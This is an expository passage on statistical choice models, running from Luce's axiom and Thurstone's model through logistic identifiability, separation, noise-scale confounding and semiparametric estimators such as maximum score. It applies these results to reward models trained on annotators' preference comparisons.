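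In 1964, the statistician Radha Laha constructed noise that is neither Gumbel nor reversed Gumbel but still has logistic differences. Yellott remarks that its formula fills at least a page and that nobody would want to base a theory of choice on it. In Thurstone's model, the differences do determine the form of the noise, because Harald Cramér proved in 1936 that if the difference between two independent noise terms is normal, both terms must be normal.

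Yellott's uniqueness theorem shows that, in the logistic case, adding one larger menu to the pairs is enough to single out Gumbel noise. Yellott assumes that the noise terms are independent and identically distributed, and that the cumulative distribution of their difference is continuous and strictly increasing. Suppose an experiment gives the choice probabilities for a set of three options and for each of its three pairs. A model with such noise then allows exactly the same probabilities as Luce's axiom if and only if the noise is Gumbel, with any location and scale. The theorem concerns all the probabilities the two theories allow as the utilities vary, so a single set of probabilities that satisfies the axiom does not establish that the noise is Gumbel.

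The independence assumption is necessary to identify the noise. A random mood that shifts the user's impressions of all the options equally never changes which one is highest, so the choices are consistent with any distribution of that mood. If correlations are unrestricted, even choices from menus of every size would not identify the noise.

Every noise distribution with logistic differences gives the same utilities from the same pairs, so an analyst who only wants the utilities doesn't need to know which one is correct. It matters to an analyst who fits a model to pairs and then predicts choices from a longer menu, because the pairs cannot show whether C's share of the three-option menu should be 66.5% or 70.2%.

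### Strength of preference or ease of comparison

Some economists reject the idea that utility can be measured from choices. The Mises Institute's *III. Utility Theory* argues that psychological magnitudes have no objective unit, and that a choice can only show that one alternative is preferred to another. A single choice does show only that, but choice probabilities have more structure. They can be tested against the quadruple condition, and if they satisfy it on a rich enough set, they determine a scale on which only the zero and unit are arbitrary. It is less clear that this scale measures how strongly the person feels.

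Yellott made a technical point that gives the reason for doubt. Applying the same increasing transformation to every noisy impression never changes which impression is largest. Options A, B and C have values of 0, 1 and 2, with random noise added to form each impression. Taking the exponential of each impression gives the options values of 1, 2.72 and 7.39, each multiplied by a random factor. The user makes the same pick every time under both descriptions, but the step from B to C is as large as the step from A to B with added noise, and 2.72 times as large with multiplied noise. The equal steps come from the convention that noise is added and has the same spread for every option.

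Evidence from outside the choice frequencies could support the convention, and Davidson and Marschak suggested wagers. A user who maximises expected utility will prefer an even chance of a or d to an even chance of b or c when u(a) + u(d) exceeds u(b) + u(c), which is the same as u(a) - u(b) exceeding u(c) - u(d). Wagers therefore give a second ranking of utility differences, and Davidson and Marschak proved that the two rankings must agree if one utility function governs both the choice frequencies and the wagers. The exponential values would generally rank the wagers differently. Their experiment tested only whether the ranking from wagers was transitive, and found an average of 10.7 cycles in 76 triples. It did not test whether the two rankings agreed.

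In a 1969 study described by He and Natenzon, Amos Tversky and Edward Russo asked prison inmates in Michigan to pick the larger rectangle from each pair they were shown. Two of the rectangles had equal areas but different shapes, and a third was slightly larger than both. The inmates correctly picked the third 85% of the time against the rectangle with a similar shape, but only 67% of the time against the other. The log-odds are 1.73 and 0.71, so a logistic analyst would infer that one difference in area was 2.4 times as large as the other, when the two were identical.

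Lottery choices, which unlike area judgments express preferences, show a similar pattern. Twenty-one Caltech students chose between two lotteries that the experimenters had adjusted until each student picked either one about half the time. A third lottery had a slightly larger prize and a slightly higher probability of winning than one of the two. Students picked it over that lottery 95% of the time, but over the other only 78% of the time. If log-odds measured only a utility difference, the two figures would be equal. Female túngara frogs choosing between recorded mating calls also depart from the logistic model. They picked call B over A in 63% of trials and A over C in 84%. Under the product rule, they should have picked B over C in 90% of trials, but they did so in 69%.

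### Moderate utility and intransitive choices

He and Natenzon account for these results with a model that Henry Halff proposed in 1976, the *moderate utility model*:

P(a,b) = F((u(a) - u(b)) / d(a,b)).

F is an increasing curve and d(a,b) measures how different the two options are. Very different options are hard to compare, so a large d moves the probability towards 1/2. The function d must behave like a distance, so going directly from a to c is never longer than going through b. If d is the same for every pair and F is logistic, this is the ordinary logistic model.

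He and Natenzon proved that choice probabilities on a finite set fit the moderate utility model if and only if they satisfy *moderate transitivity*. This requires that when a beats b and b beats c at least half the time, P(a,c) exceeds the smaller of P(a,b) and P(b,c), unless all three are equal. The distance property explains this requirement. The numerator for a against c is the sum of the other two numerators, while its denominator is at most the sum of the other two denominators, so the ratio can't fall below the smaller of the other two.

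The conditions can be ordered by strength, as shown here for a user who picks a over b 70% of the time and b over c 80% of the time.

| Condition | What P(a,c) must be | Model for three options |
|---|---|---|
| Weak transitivity | Above 50% | A consistent order |
| Moderate transitivity | Above 70% | Utility difference divided by distance |
| Strong transitivity | Above 80% | Any increasing curve of the utility difference |
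| Product rule | 90.3% | Logistic |

The choices in all the experiments with rectangles, lotteries and frogs violate strong transitivity but satisfy moderate transitivity. The moderate model still makes useful predictions. He and Natenzon count the ways of ordering the pairwise probabilities from largest to smallest. With three options, moderate transitivity permits two-thirds of the orderings that weak transitivity allows, and with five, fewer than one in 17.

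The extra flexibility makes utilities harder to recover. He and Natenzon show that the choices still reveal the order of the utilities and some facts about which options are closer together, such as that the third rectangle is closer to the one with a similar shape, but do not determine u, d and F. The proof of their main theorem uses each option's rank as its utility and fits the choice probabilities by adjusting the distances and the curve. The problem remains even when the data fit a logistic model perfectly. Suppose the log-odds are 1 for B over A, 2 for C over B and 3 for C over A. Utilities of 0, 1 and 3 explain them with a logistic curve and equal distances. Utilities of 0, 1 and 2 explain them equally well if the distance is 1 between A and B, 1/2 between B and C, and 2/3 between A and C. These distances obey the triangle inequality, so the choices cannot distinguish the two descriptions,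 although only the first makes the step from B to C twice as large as the step from A to B. Passing the product rule therefore does not show that all pairs are equally easy to compare, and an analyst has to assume that or measure the distances separately.

Some choices do not fit even the moderate model. In 1969, Tversky published an experiment with gambles that ran in small steps from a 7 in 24 chance of $5.00 to an 11 in 24 chance of $4.00. Some students chose the larger prize between neighbouring gambles, where the chances looked nearly the same, but chose the better odds between the two ends, where the difference was obvious, so their preferences formed a cycle. Tversky had selected these students because they seemed likely to behave this way, so the experiment shows that such cycles exist but gives little evidence of how common they are. When the true majority choices form a cycle, no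 utility function can rank the options correctly, whatever curve the model uses. A cycle in pooled data is harder to interpret, because combining the answers of people who each have a consistent ranking can also produce one.

### What a logistic fit recovers when the model is false

An analyst can fit a logistic model to any of these records. Pukdee and colleagues ask what the result means when the data consist of triples, each with a context x (such as a question), a chosen response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻. Their first result restates the product rule for such data. Let P(x, y, y') be the probability that a record has context x with y chosen and y' rejected. The choice probabilities are logistic if and only if some positive function h satisfies

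P(x, y, y') / P(x, y', y) = h(x, y) / h(x, y')

for every pair that appears in the data. The left side is the odds of y over y', and h plays the part of Luce's v, so the utility is log h.

Their second result gives one way for this to happen. Suppose that, for a given context, the chosen response comes from a distribution p₊ and the rejected response comes independently from another distribution p₋. The odds of y over y' are then

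[p₊(y)/p₋(y)] / [p₊(y')/p₋(y')],

which has exactly the required form. The logistic model holds, and the utility of y is log(p₊(y)/p₋(y)). A response that is three times as common among the chosen ones as among the rejected ones gets a utility of log 3, or about 1.10.

A developer can create such data on purpose by taking "good" answers from one generator and "bad" answers from another. The data will fit the logistic model perfectly even though nobody has compared any two answers, and the fitted utilities will describe the two generators. This matters to the dispute over strength of preference because even a perfect fit does not guarantee that anyone made a choice.

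The converse of the second result is weaker. If the choice probabilities are logistic, some distribution with independent chosen and rejected responses has the same choice probabilities, but the responses in the actual data need not be independent. Dependence therefore suggests that the logistic model is misspecified but does not prove it. Pukdee and colleagues give the example of a chosen response that someone made by editing the rejected one. The two are then closely related, and the logistic model may be misspecified.

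Their projection result, that a misspecified fit gives the closest logistic approximation to the true choice probabilities, follows from the form of the training loss. The average loss equals a constant multiple of the average Kullback-Leibler divergence plus a term that does not depend on the utilities, so the same utilities minimise both.

To check this, Pukdee and colleagues simulated 16 items, used as both contexts and responses, with true scores between -1 and 1 from a small neural network. They generated one set of choices from the logistic model. For the second set, they altered the choice probabilities so that no logistic utilities could reproduce them, but kept the scores of the closest logistic approximation the same. They then trained a network of the same design on each set. The table gives averages over five runs.

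| Choices | Samples | Error in scores | Error in choice probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 128 | 0.242 | 0.069 |
| Logistic | 131,072 | 0.098 | 0.028 |
| Non-logistic | 128 | 0.253 | 0.102 |
| Non-logistic | 131,072 | 0.073 | 0.066 |

The score errors are root-mean-square distances from the target, and the probability errors are average absolute differences. The fitted scores approach the same target whether or not the choices are logistic. With non-logistic choices, however, the predicted probabilities are still wrong by an average of 6.6 percentage points after 131,072 samples, and part of that error would remain with unlimited data. A reader couldn't detect this problem from the scores alone, since they ended up slightly closer to the target in the non-logistic case.

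The target is stable partly because the researchers chose an alteration that left it unchanged. In ordinary misspecified data, the target depends on which pairs the analyst shows most often, as it did for the user whose log-odds did not add up. Scores that converge as the data grow are therefore not evidence that the model is right. To check the model, an analyst can compare observed and predicted probabilities for pairs that recur. When almost every pair of responses is new, as with long written answers, the analyst can instead test whether chosen and rejected responses are independent given the context. Pukdee and colleagues expect this test to be difficult for high-dimensional data.

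## From 1974: features, and why utility scale mixes with noise

Estimating a separate number for each option becomes impractical when there are thousands of options or when new ones keep arriving. In his 1974 paper on conditional logit, Daniel McFadden instead treated utility as a weighted sum of an option's measurable features. For a commuter choosing between journeys that have scores for speed and comfort,

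u(a) = w₁ · speed(a) + w₂ · comfort(a).

The analyst now has two weights to estimate, however many journeys there are. The price is the assumption that utility really has this form.

### Which weights the choices determine

Write x(a) for the list of option a's feature scores and w·x(a) for their weighted sum. The log-odds of a over b are then β w·(x(a) - x(b)). Set β to 1 for now, and suppose that two sets of weights, w and v, both give the true probabilities. Subtracting one set of log-odds from the other leaves

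(w - v)·(x(a) - x(b)) = 0 for every compared pair.

So w - v is at right angles to every feature difference the user has faced. If those differences span the feature space, w - v must be zero, and the weights are identified. With K features, this requires K linearly independent differences.

The condition fails when features always move together. Suppose that in every pair the faster journey is also more comfortable by the same amount. The choices then determine only w₁ + w₂, and weights of (1, 2), (3, 0) and (0, 3) all fit equally well. For a journey that is one unit faster but one unit less comfortable than its rival, these weights give log-odds of -1, 3 and -3, respectively. Including one comparison of that kind would identify both weights. If the two features move together in almost every pair, the weights are identified but the estimates are imprecise.

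Features can also connect options that the comparison graph leaves separate. In the earlier example, a user compared A only with B and C only with D, so the order between the two pairs was unknown. Suppose A, B, C and D have feature scores of (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, 2). If the log-odds are 1 for B over A and 2 for D over C, then w₁ is 1 and w₂ is 2. The utilities are 0, 1, 3 and 5, so C ranks above B, although nobody compared them. This ranking could be wrong if C has a drawback that the scores miss.

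Any term that is the same for both options cancels out of the difference in utility. If the analyst adds a term for the commuter's age to the utility of every journey, the differences stay the same, so the analyst cannot tell from the choices whether older commuters enjoy travelling less. Age matters only if it interacts with a feature. If the weight on comfort is w₂ + c × age, the analyst can estimate c from commuters of different ages who choose between journeys that differ in comfort. Rodríguez therefore distinguishes attributes of the options, such as cost, from characteristics of the chooser, such as income, in *The Conditional Logit Model*.

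The effect of position does not cancel, because one option is on the left and the other on the right. *How Indecisiveness in Choice Behaviour affects the Magnitude of Parameter Estimates obtained* describes an experiment in which one person repeatedly tried to pick the redder of two boxes on a screen. Each side was redder equally often, but the person picked the left one about 60% of the time. Position therefore acts as another feature, and the analyst can estimate its weight if the better option is sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right.

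The same algebra applies to reward models, whose last layer is a weighted sum of features that a neural network computes from the prompt and the answer. LLaMA 7B, a language model released in 2023, has 4,096 of these features, according to Liu and colleagues. Any part of the reward that depends only on the prompt cancels, and the comparisons identify only the combinations of weights that affect differences between answers.

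### Separation

Even when the weights are identified, a finite sample can fail to give them finite estimates. For each recorded choice, let d be the chosen option's features minus the rejected option's. If some weights w make w·d positive for every choice, they predict every choice correctly. Scaling up w then always raises the likelihood, so no finite estimate maximizes it, as with an undefeated option.

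Albert and Anderson called this *complete separation* in 1984. They also described *quasi-complete separation*, in which some set of weights never predicts the wrong choice but gives a tie on at least one pick. This also prevents a finite estimate. A unique finite estimate exists only when every set of weights, other than all zeros, gets at least one pick wrong. Ford's condition on wins and losses is the special case in which each option is its own feature and one utility is set to zero.

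Software does not always detect the problem. Mugnier (2020), in *On the Existence of Conditional Maximum Likelihood Estimates of the Binary Logit*, extends Albert and Anderson's conditions to a model with a separate constant for each person. The paper also gives an artificial dataset for which a standard Stata command returns spurious estimates.

David Firth published the best-known correction for infinite estimates in 1993, though he was trying to reduce bias in small samples. He added to the log-likelihood half the logarithm of the determinant of the information matrix, which measures how precisely the data determine the weights. This term falls without limit as the probabilities approach 0 or 1, so it keeps the estimates finite. With a single pair of options, the correction is the same as adding half a win to each side. If B beats A ten times out of ten, the estimated difference becomes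 log(10.5/0.5), or 3.04, instead of infinity. The true difference in the earlier example was 1. Firth's correction gives a usable number, but its size depends heavily on the added half-wins.

Separation is much more common with many features, because there are more ways to fit the record by accident. In 1965, Thomas Cover derived a formula that applies to users who pick completely at random. With 100 features whose differences have no special alignment, the chance that some set of weights predicts every pick is 99.9% for 160 comparisons, 50% for 200 and 0.5% for 240. Emmanuel Candès and Pragya Sur later proved that a similarly sharp threshold exists when choices follow a logistic model and the features are normally distributed. The threshold rises as preferences get stronger. If the log-odds have a standard deviation of 2 across pairs, the threshold is about 2.9 comparisons per feature, compared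 with 2 for random picks.

Sur and Candès also showed that estimates can be much too large even when they are finite. With five observations per feature and log-odds whose standard deviation is about 2.2, the estimated weights are on average about 1.5 times their true values. The ratios between weights are roughly right, but the inflation makes the user's choices look more consistent than they are.

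### Choice precision times weight

A deeper problem is that even unlimited data can't separate the size of the weights from choice precision. For example, Ana has weights of (1, 2) on speed and comfort and a choice precision of 2, while Ben has weights of (2, 4) and a choice precision of 1.

| Difference in speed, comfort | Ana's log-odds | Ben's log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 2 × 1 = 2 | 1 × 2 = 2 | 88.1% |
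| 0, 1 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 1 × 4 = 4 | 98.2% |
| 1, -1 | 2 × (-1) = -2 | 1 × (-2) = -2 | 11.9% |
| 2, -1 | 2 × 0 = 0 | 1 × 0 = 0 | 50% |

Ana and Ben have the same choice probabilities for every pair, because β and w enter the model only as a product. The data identify that product, (2, 4), and therefore the ratio of the weights. Both commuters would give up two units of speed for one of comfort. But Ben may care twice as much about both features and choose half as precisely, and no record of choices could distinguish him from Ana. Software that reports weights of (2, 4) has set β to 1. Hess and Rose write in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?* that this normalisation is another way of saying that only the product is estimated. Dropping the logistic assumption does not remove the ambiguity.

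If the analyst only wants to rank journeys for Ana and for Ben, or predict their choices, there is nothing to recover, since utility has no natural unit and the two can be treated as having the same preferences in different units. This view is less convincing when precision varies for reasons unrelated to preference, such as tiredness. In the experiment with red boxes, the subject had no preference to express, so the estimated weight on redness measured only how well that person could tell the colours apart. A marketing analyst who found different weights for two groups of customers could easily mistake a difference in precision for a difference in taste.

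### Why an omitted feature shrinks every weight

Some of what looks like noise is really a feature that the analyst didn't measure. Suppose commuters also care about scenery, which is unrelated to speed and comfort in the pairs on offer. With normal noise, as in Thurstone's model, a commuter picks a over b when

w·d + s z + e > 0,

where d is the difference in measured features, z is the standardised difference in scenery, s is its weight, and e is standard normal noise. An analyst who could see z would estimate w correctly. Without it, s z + e acts as a single noise term. If z is also normal and independent of e, their variances add up to 1 + s², and the choice probability is

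Φ( w·d / √(1 + s²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. Every estimated weight is therefore too small by the same factor. The weights shrink to 71% of their true size when s is 1, and to half when s is √3. This result is exact for the normal link, known as *probit*. Allison (1999), in *Comparing Logit and Probit Coefficients Across Groups*, notes that the logistic model gives a very close approximation to the same shrinkage if the omitted term has a logistic distribution.

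In ordinary linear regression, by contrast, leaving out a feature does not bias the weights on the other features if it is uncorrelated with those features. In a binary model, adding scenery would raise the weight on speed even though scenery and speed are unrelated. An analyst who compares the weight on speed before and after adding scenery could wrongly conclude that scenery had been hiding some of the effect of speed. Karlson, Holm and Breen (2009) warn against such comparisons in *Comparing Regression Coefficients Between Models using Logit and Probit*. They instead add to the smaller model the part of the new feature that the original features do not predict, so that both models contain the same amount of noise.

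The smaller weights correctly describe how the share of commuters choosing a journey changes with its speed, averaged over scenery. But they understate how much speed changes the log-odds of a choice when the scenery is known.

### Comparing two groups

Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere set out the consequences for market research in 1993. If two groups have the same tastes but different precision, one group's estimated weights should all be the same multiple of the other's, so plotting one set against the other should give a straight line through the origin. Swait and Louviere proposed first testing whether the weights are equal after allowing for this multiple, and only then testing whether the multiple is 1.

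Allison showed how much the conclusion can depend on this step, using data on 301 male and 177 female biochemists in the United States. The outcome was whether an assistant professor was promoted in a given year, which has the same mathematical form as a choice between promoting and waiting. Separate logistic fits for men and women gave the following weights.

| Feature | Men | Women | Women's weight / men's |
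|---|---|---|---|
| Years in post | 1.909 | 1.408 | 0.74 |
| Years in post, squared | -0.143 | -0.096 | 0.67 |
| Selectivity of undergraduate college | 0.216 | 0.055 | 0.25 |
| Number of articles | 0.074 | 0.034 | 0.46 |
| Prestige of department | -0.431 | -0.371 | 0.86 |

Each additional article raised the odds of promotion by about 8% for men and 4% for women, a significant difference on a standard test. This could reflect discrimination, but all five ratios of women's coefficients to men's are below 1, which we would also expect if unmeasured factors affected women's promotions more. Allison cited evidence that women's careers were more varied at the time.

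Allison then fitted a model with one set of weights for both groups and a free ratio between their noise levels. The estimated standard deviation of the noise was 26% lower for men. Letting all the weights differ did not improve the fit significantly (p = 0.13). When only the weight on articles could differ, it was 0.072 for men and 0.041 for women, and the difference was no longer significant. These data therefore cannot rule out a difference in noise as the explanation. They also don't show that departments valued men's and women's articles equally, because a gap of that size would matter a great deal if it were real. Allison also warned against drawing substantive conclusions from such a reduced set of features, and noted that larger models of the same careers showed no systematic tendency for men's weights to be larger.

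Hoetker (2004), in *Confounded Coefficients*, used simulations to test how large a difference in noise has to be before it misleads. When two groups had identical true weights, a standard test at the 5% level should have found a difference in about 50 of 1,000 datasets. It found one in 223 when one group had 1.2 times as much noise as the other, and in 923 when it had 1.6 times as much. The confound can also hide or reverse a real difference. In another simulation, a feature mattered 25% more to the group with three times the noise. The test found a significant difference in the right direction in only 4 of 1,000 datasets, and in the wrong direction in 94.

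Allison's correction needs at least one feature to have the same true weight in both groups, because that feature reveals the noise ratio. The choice data can't confirm this assumption. If every true weight were 40% smaller for women, Allison's test would attribute the whole difference to noise, however large the sample. Allison admitted this but thought the method suitable for routine use. Williams (2009) argued in *Using Heterogeneous Choice Models to Compare Logit and Probit Coefficients Across Groups* that the method can have serious problems. Williams turned to a broader family of models in which the noise can depend on several measured characteristics. These models also require assumptions about what affects the noise and what affects the weights.

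*Group comparisons in logit and probit using predicted probabilities* (2009) compares probabilities, which avoids having to separate weights from noise. An analyst can use the data to test whether a man and a woman with 20 articles each have the same chance of promotion. For many practical purposes this is the more important question, but answering it does not show whether the department values an article equally for men and women.

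Letting precision and weights vary randomly from person to person doesn't solve the problem either. *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* does this, and its supporters have taken good fits as evidence that much of the variation between people is in their precision. Hess and Rose reply that a model with correlated weights already allows for such variation, since a change in precision makes all of a person's weights rise or fall together, and tastes could also vary in that way. They attribute the better fit to a more flexible distribution of the product of precision and weights. Their objection does not apply to studies that measure precision separately, possibly through response times.

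### Annotators who differ in reliability

AI developers face the same problem when they combine labels from several annotators. Suppose two annotators judge answers by the same reward function, but the careful one has a choice precision of 2 and the hurried one has a precision of 1. When two answers' rewards differ by 1, the careful annotator picks the better answer 88% of the time and the hurried annotator picks it 73% of the time.

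If both annotators label the same pairs, the developer can estimate their relative reliability. The careful annotator's log-odds should be twice the hurried annotator's on every pair. Setting one precision to 1 then fixes the unit, and the model can give more weight to the careful annotator's labels. If the ratio changes from pair to pair, the annotators probably differ in what they value, or one of them is reliable only on certain subjects. A constant ratio supports the assumption of a shared reward function but doesn't prove it, since the hurried annotator may care half as much about everything.

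The problem is worse if the annotators label different material. Suppose the careful one labels only programming answers and the hurried one only medical answers. A model that fixes precision at 1 for both will estimate a reward gap of 2 in programming and 1 in medicine, although the true gaps are equal. Training on these rewards would push a language model harder towards good programming answers than towards good medical ones. Having both annotators label some of the same pairs would reveal the difference in their precision.

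Mixing their labels evenly also distorts the rewards, though less severely. For true reward gaps of 1 and 2, the average probabilities of picking the better answer are 80.6% and 93.1%. The corresponding log-odds are 1.42 and 2.61, so the larger gap appears 1.83 times as large as the smaller one instead of twice as large. The average of two logistic curves with different precisions is not logistic, so a single logistic model is misspecified even though a separate one would fit each annotator perfectly.

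### When the noise depends on the answer

Noise can also vary between answers. A joke may delight some readers and annoy others, while a plain factual answer gets much the same reaction from everyone. If 60% of annotators prefer the joke, the Bradley-Terry model can represent this only as a small difference in reward, even though the joke might have a much higher average reward and a very wide spread.

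Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, study a model that gives each answer a mean reward r and a standard deviation s, both of which depend on the prompt. Reactions follow a normal distribution, as in Thurstone's theory, so the probability of picking answer 1 over answer 2 is

Φ( (r₁ - r₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²) ).

The comparisons determine neither the usual additive constant nor the scale, because multiplying all the means and standard deviations by the same positive number changes no probability. Even if we fix the scale by setting one standard deviation to 1, a single pair doesn't determine the gap between the means. A gap of 1 gives a probability of 76% if the other standard deviation is 1, and so does a gap of 2 if it is 2.65. Comparing the same answers with many others would narrow the possibilities, as Thurstone's count of equations and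 unknowns suggests, but preference datasets often include an answer in only one pair.

The proposed solution is to ask two yes-or-no questions about each answer on its own, such as whether it is at least acceptable and whether it is good. Each question sets a bar, or *anchor*, at a fixed level of reward, τ₁ for the lower bar and τ₂ for the higher. If q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities that the answer clears them, let z₁ and z₂ be the corresponding normal quantiles. Then

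z₁ = (r - τ₁)/s and z₂ = (r - τ₂)/s.

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes r, which gives

s = (τ₂ - τ₁)/(z₁ - z₂) and r = τ₁ + s z₁.

If the bars are at 0 and 1, an answer that clears the lower bar 84.1% of the time and the higher one 50% of the time has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so its mean and standard deviation are both 1. Another answer that clears the higher bar equally often but the lower one only 69.1% of the time also has a mean of 1, but its standard deviation is 2. A direct comparison of the two answers would give 50% and would not show the difference in spread.

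One question is not enough because it gives one equation for two unknowns. Two questions identify the mean and the spread even without comparisons, although comparisons make the estimates more precise. The bars set the zero and the unit, and they have to mean the same thing throughout. If each annotator has their own idea of "good", differences between bars can look like differences between answers. Fang and colleagues also point out that bars placed too close together give nearly the same information twice, while very high or low bars produce almost no variation in the replies.

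They tested the method on simulated data with known means and standard deviations, using 10,000 training examples and averaging over 20 runs. The model with anchors recovered both, while the same model without anchors did not. Its accuracy rose with more anchor labels and fell as they corrupted more of the labels, but it remained more accurate than the model without anchors even when 40% of the labels were wrong.

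The tests on language models are weaker evidence for the theory because the anchors came from models rather than people. The researchers took scores from an existing reward model, Skywork, or one of two DeepSeek language models, and placed the bars at the 25th and 75th percentiles. The next table gives the accuracy of reward models built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and trained on two sets of human comparisons. The benchmarks, RewardBench and PPE-P, check whether a reward model scores the preferred answer higher. The last column gives the accuracy of the anchor source.

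| Reward model | MultiPref: RewardBench / PPE-P | HelpSteer2: RewardBench / PPE-P | Anchor source: RewardBench / PPE-P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 72.6% / 60.4% | 87.1% / 60.4% | none |
| Mean and spread, no anchors | 78.3% / 60.9% | 88.2% / 60.4% | none |
| Skywork anchors | 82.9% / 61.3% | 88.0% / 61.5% | 93.1% / 66.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro anchors | 80.7% / 60.5% | 88.8% / 61.8% | 86.1% / 59.3% |
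| DeepSeek-V4-Flash anchors | 83.1% / 61.0% | 87.6% / 61.3% | 81.7% / 57.6% |

Anchors considerably improved RewardBench accuracy after training on MultiPref. The other gains were small, and two of the three anchor sources slightly reduced RewardBench accuracy after training on HelpSteer2. Some of the improvement may come from copying a capable judge, since the anchors add new information about quality as well as fixing the scale. Copying can't be the whole explanation, because the MultiPref model with Flash anchors did better than Flash itself on both benchmarks. A Bradley-Terry model trained with the same scores would have been a useful comparison. The estimated spread is hard to interpret, because a single judge's score doesn't measure how much human reactions vary.

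The researchers also used the reward models to train a small language model, and had a separate, larger reward model grade its answers. The grades stayed high with anchors but fell quickly with the mean-and-spread model without them. When the researchers instead used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers, they got better grades by ranking answers by a low quantile of their estimated reward distributions, which penalises answers with a wide spread.

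## From 1975: recovering preferences when the link is unknown

Most of the methods so far use an assumed curve to convert a choice probability into a utility difference, and analysts can rarely tell from the data whether that curve is right. In the earlier example, where a beat b and b beat c 70% of the time, the logistic and normal curves predicted that a would beat c 84.5% and 85.3% of the time. With roughly 8,000 comparisons of a and c, a standard test would detect that gap only about half the time. An analyst who also had to estimate both 70% figures would need about 18,000 comparisons of each of the three pairs for the same chance of detecting it.

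Starting in 1975, economists asked how much they could learn about preferences without choosing a link function. When utility is a weighted sum of features, they can learn nearly everything about the weights that a logistic fit would reveal, though this sometimes takes much more data.

### Maximum score

In Charles Manski's 1975 version of the problem, a commuter picks journey a over journey b when

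w·d + e > 0,

where w holds the weights, d is the difference in the journeys' features and e is noise. Manski assumed only that the noise has a median of zero for every d, so it favours each journey equally often. The commuter then picks a more than half the time exactly when w·d is positive. The noise can have any shape, and both its shape and its spread can change from pair to pair.

His *maximum score* estimate is the set of weights that gives the chosen journey the larger weighted sum in as many choices as possible. Doubling every weight doesn't change which journey has the larger sum, so the method finds only the direction of w, and the analyst sets its length by convention. This is a small loss, since a logistic fit can't separate the size of the weights from choice precision either. But maximum score predicts only which journey the commuter will usually pick, not how often they will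 pick it.

The method needs a feature that varies widely. Suppose the true weights on speed and comfort are 1 and 1.7, and journeys differ by at most one whole step on each feature. The only informative trade-off is one step of speed against one of comfort. The commuter usually chooses comfort, which shows only that comfort has the larger weight. If journeys can differ by up to three whole steps, the commuter's majority choices show that the ratio of the comfort weight to the speed weight is between 1.5 and 2. Identifying the ratio as exactly 1.7 requires a feature that varies continuously, such as journey time.

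*Operational Characteristics of Maximum Score Estimation* (Manski and Thompson, 1985) gives a sufficient condition, which is that the features are not redundant and at least one can take any value on the number line. *Sharp and Robust Estimation of Partially Identified Discrete Response Models* (Khan, Komarova and Nekipelov, 2023) studies the case where every feature is discrete. The choices may then only narrow the weights to a set of possible values, and maximum score converges to a larger set, so it does not use all the information in the choices.

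Maximum score also converges slowly. Kim and Pollard proved in 1990 that its error shrinks with the cube root of the sample size, so halving the error takes eight times as much data, compared with four times for logistic regression. A rough calculation explains the cube root. Tilting the weights away from the truth by a small angle δ changes the predictions for a share of pairs proportional to δ. In these pairs, the probability of choosing the better option exceeds 50% by an amount that is also of order δ. The true weights therefore beat the tilted ones by about δ² in the share of correct predictions. In a sample of n pairs, chance moves that difference by about √(δ/n), because only the affected pairs contribute to it. The data can separate the two sets of weights once δ² exceeds √(δ/n), or when δ is larger than about n^(-1/3).

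*Estimation of Semiparametric Models* (Powell, 1994) describes Gary Chamberlain's proof that no well-behaved estimator can reach the usual n^(-1/2) rate under the median assumption alone. In 1992, Joel Horowitz achieved faster convergence by adding smoothness assumptions and replacing the all-or-nothing count of correct predictions with a gradual one. His estimator's error shrinks at least as fast as n^(-2/5), and the rate can come close to n^(-1/2) under stronger smoothness assumptions.

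Manski and Thompson compared maximum score with logistic regression in simulations with one feature and an intercept. When the noise had the same spread for every observation, logistic regression was more accurate even if the noise was not logistic, and maximum score's typical error was 1.2 to 2.0 times as large. With two strongly uneven patterns of noise, logistic regression's errors were up to 9.4 times as large as those of maximum score. In one setting, logistic regression estimated a negative slope when the true slope was positive. An analyst therefore has good reason to use maximum score if they suspect that noise varies a lot between pairs, but little reason if they doubt only the shape of the curve.

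### One unknown curve for every pair

If we assume that the noise has the same distribution for every pair, the model is less general than Manski's, but the estimates can converge faster. The choice probability becomes F(w·d), where F is an unknown increasing curve that all pairs share. Pairs with choice probabilities far from one half now help to estimate the weights, because any two pairs with the same w·d must have the same choice probability.

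Stephen Cosslett proposed in 1983 to estimate the curve and the weights together. For each trial set of weights, the analyst sorts the picks by w·d and finds the increasing curve that fits the outcomes best, which statisticians call *profiling* the curve. Suppose the outcomes of five picks, sorted this way, are 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, where 1 means that the commuter picked the first journey in the pair. The second and third are out of order, so the fitting algorithm averages them and gives probabilities of 0, 1/2, 1/2, 1 and 1. The likelihood is 1/4. Different weights that sorted the same picks into 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 would have a likelihood of 1, so the analyst would prefer them. Cosslett proved that the estimated weights and curve both converge to the truth, but when Powell wrote, nobody had worked out the distribution of the estimation errors, which an analyst needs to calculate standard errors.

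Aaron Han's *maximum rank correlation* method, from 1987, estimates the weights without estimating the curve. For each pair of picks with different outcomes, it checks whether the pick with outcome 1 has the larger w·d, and it chooses the weights that pass this check most often. Maximum score compares each w·d only with zero, while Han's method compares it with the w·d of every pick with the opposite outcome. Averaging over these thresholds smooths out the jumps that make maximum score converge slowly. Robert Sherman proved in 1993 that the error of Han's method shrinks at the square-root rate and is approximately normal in large samples.

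Cosslett (1987), in *Efficiency Bounds for Distribution-Free Estimators*, derived the smallest variance that any regular estimator can achieve when the curve is unknown. Han's maximum rank correlation estimator generally has a larger variance, but Klein and Spady (1993), in *An Efficient Semiparametric Estimator for Binary Response Models*, reached the bound with a smoother version of profiling. They estimate the choice probability for a pick by averaging the outcomes of other picks with similar values of w·d, giving the closest ones the most weight. Their method doesn't require the curve to be increasing, and it allows the noise to vary between pairs if it depends only on w·d, although the proof of efficiency requires noise that is independent of the features.

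In simulations, Klein and Spady found that not knowing the curve may reduce accuracy only modestly. *Indirect Estimation of Semiparametric Binary Choice Models* (2014) reports that applied researchers have found their method hard to use, and proposes a simpler alternative.

### When logistic regression finds the right direction anyway

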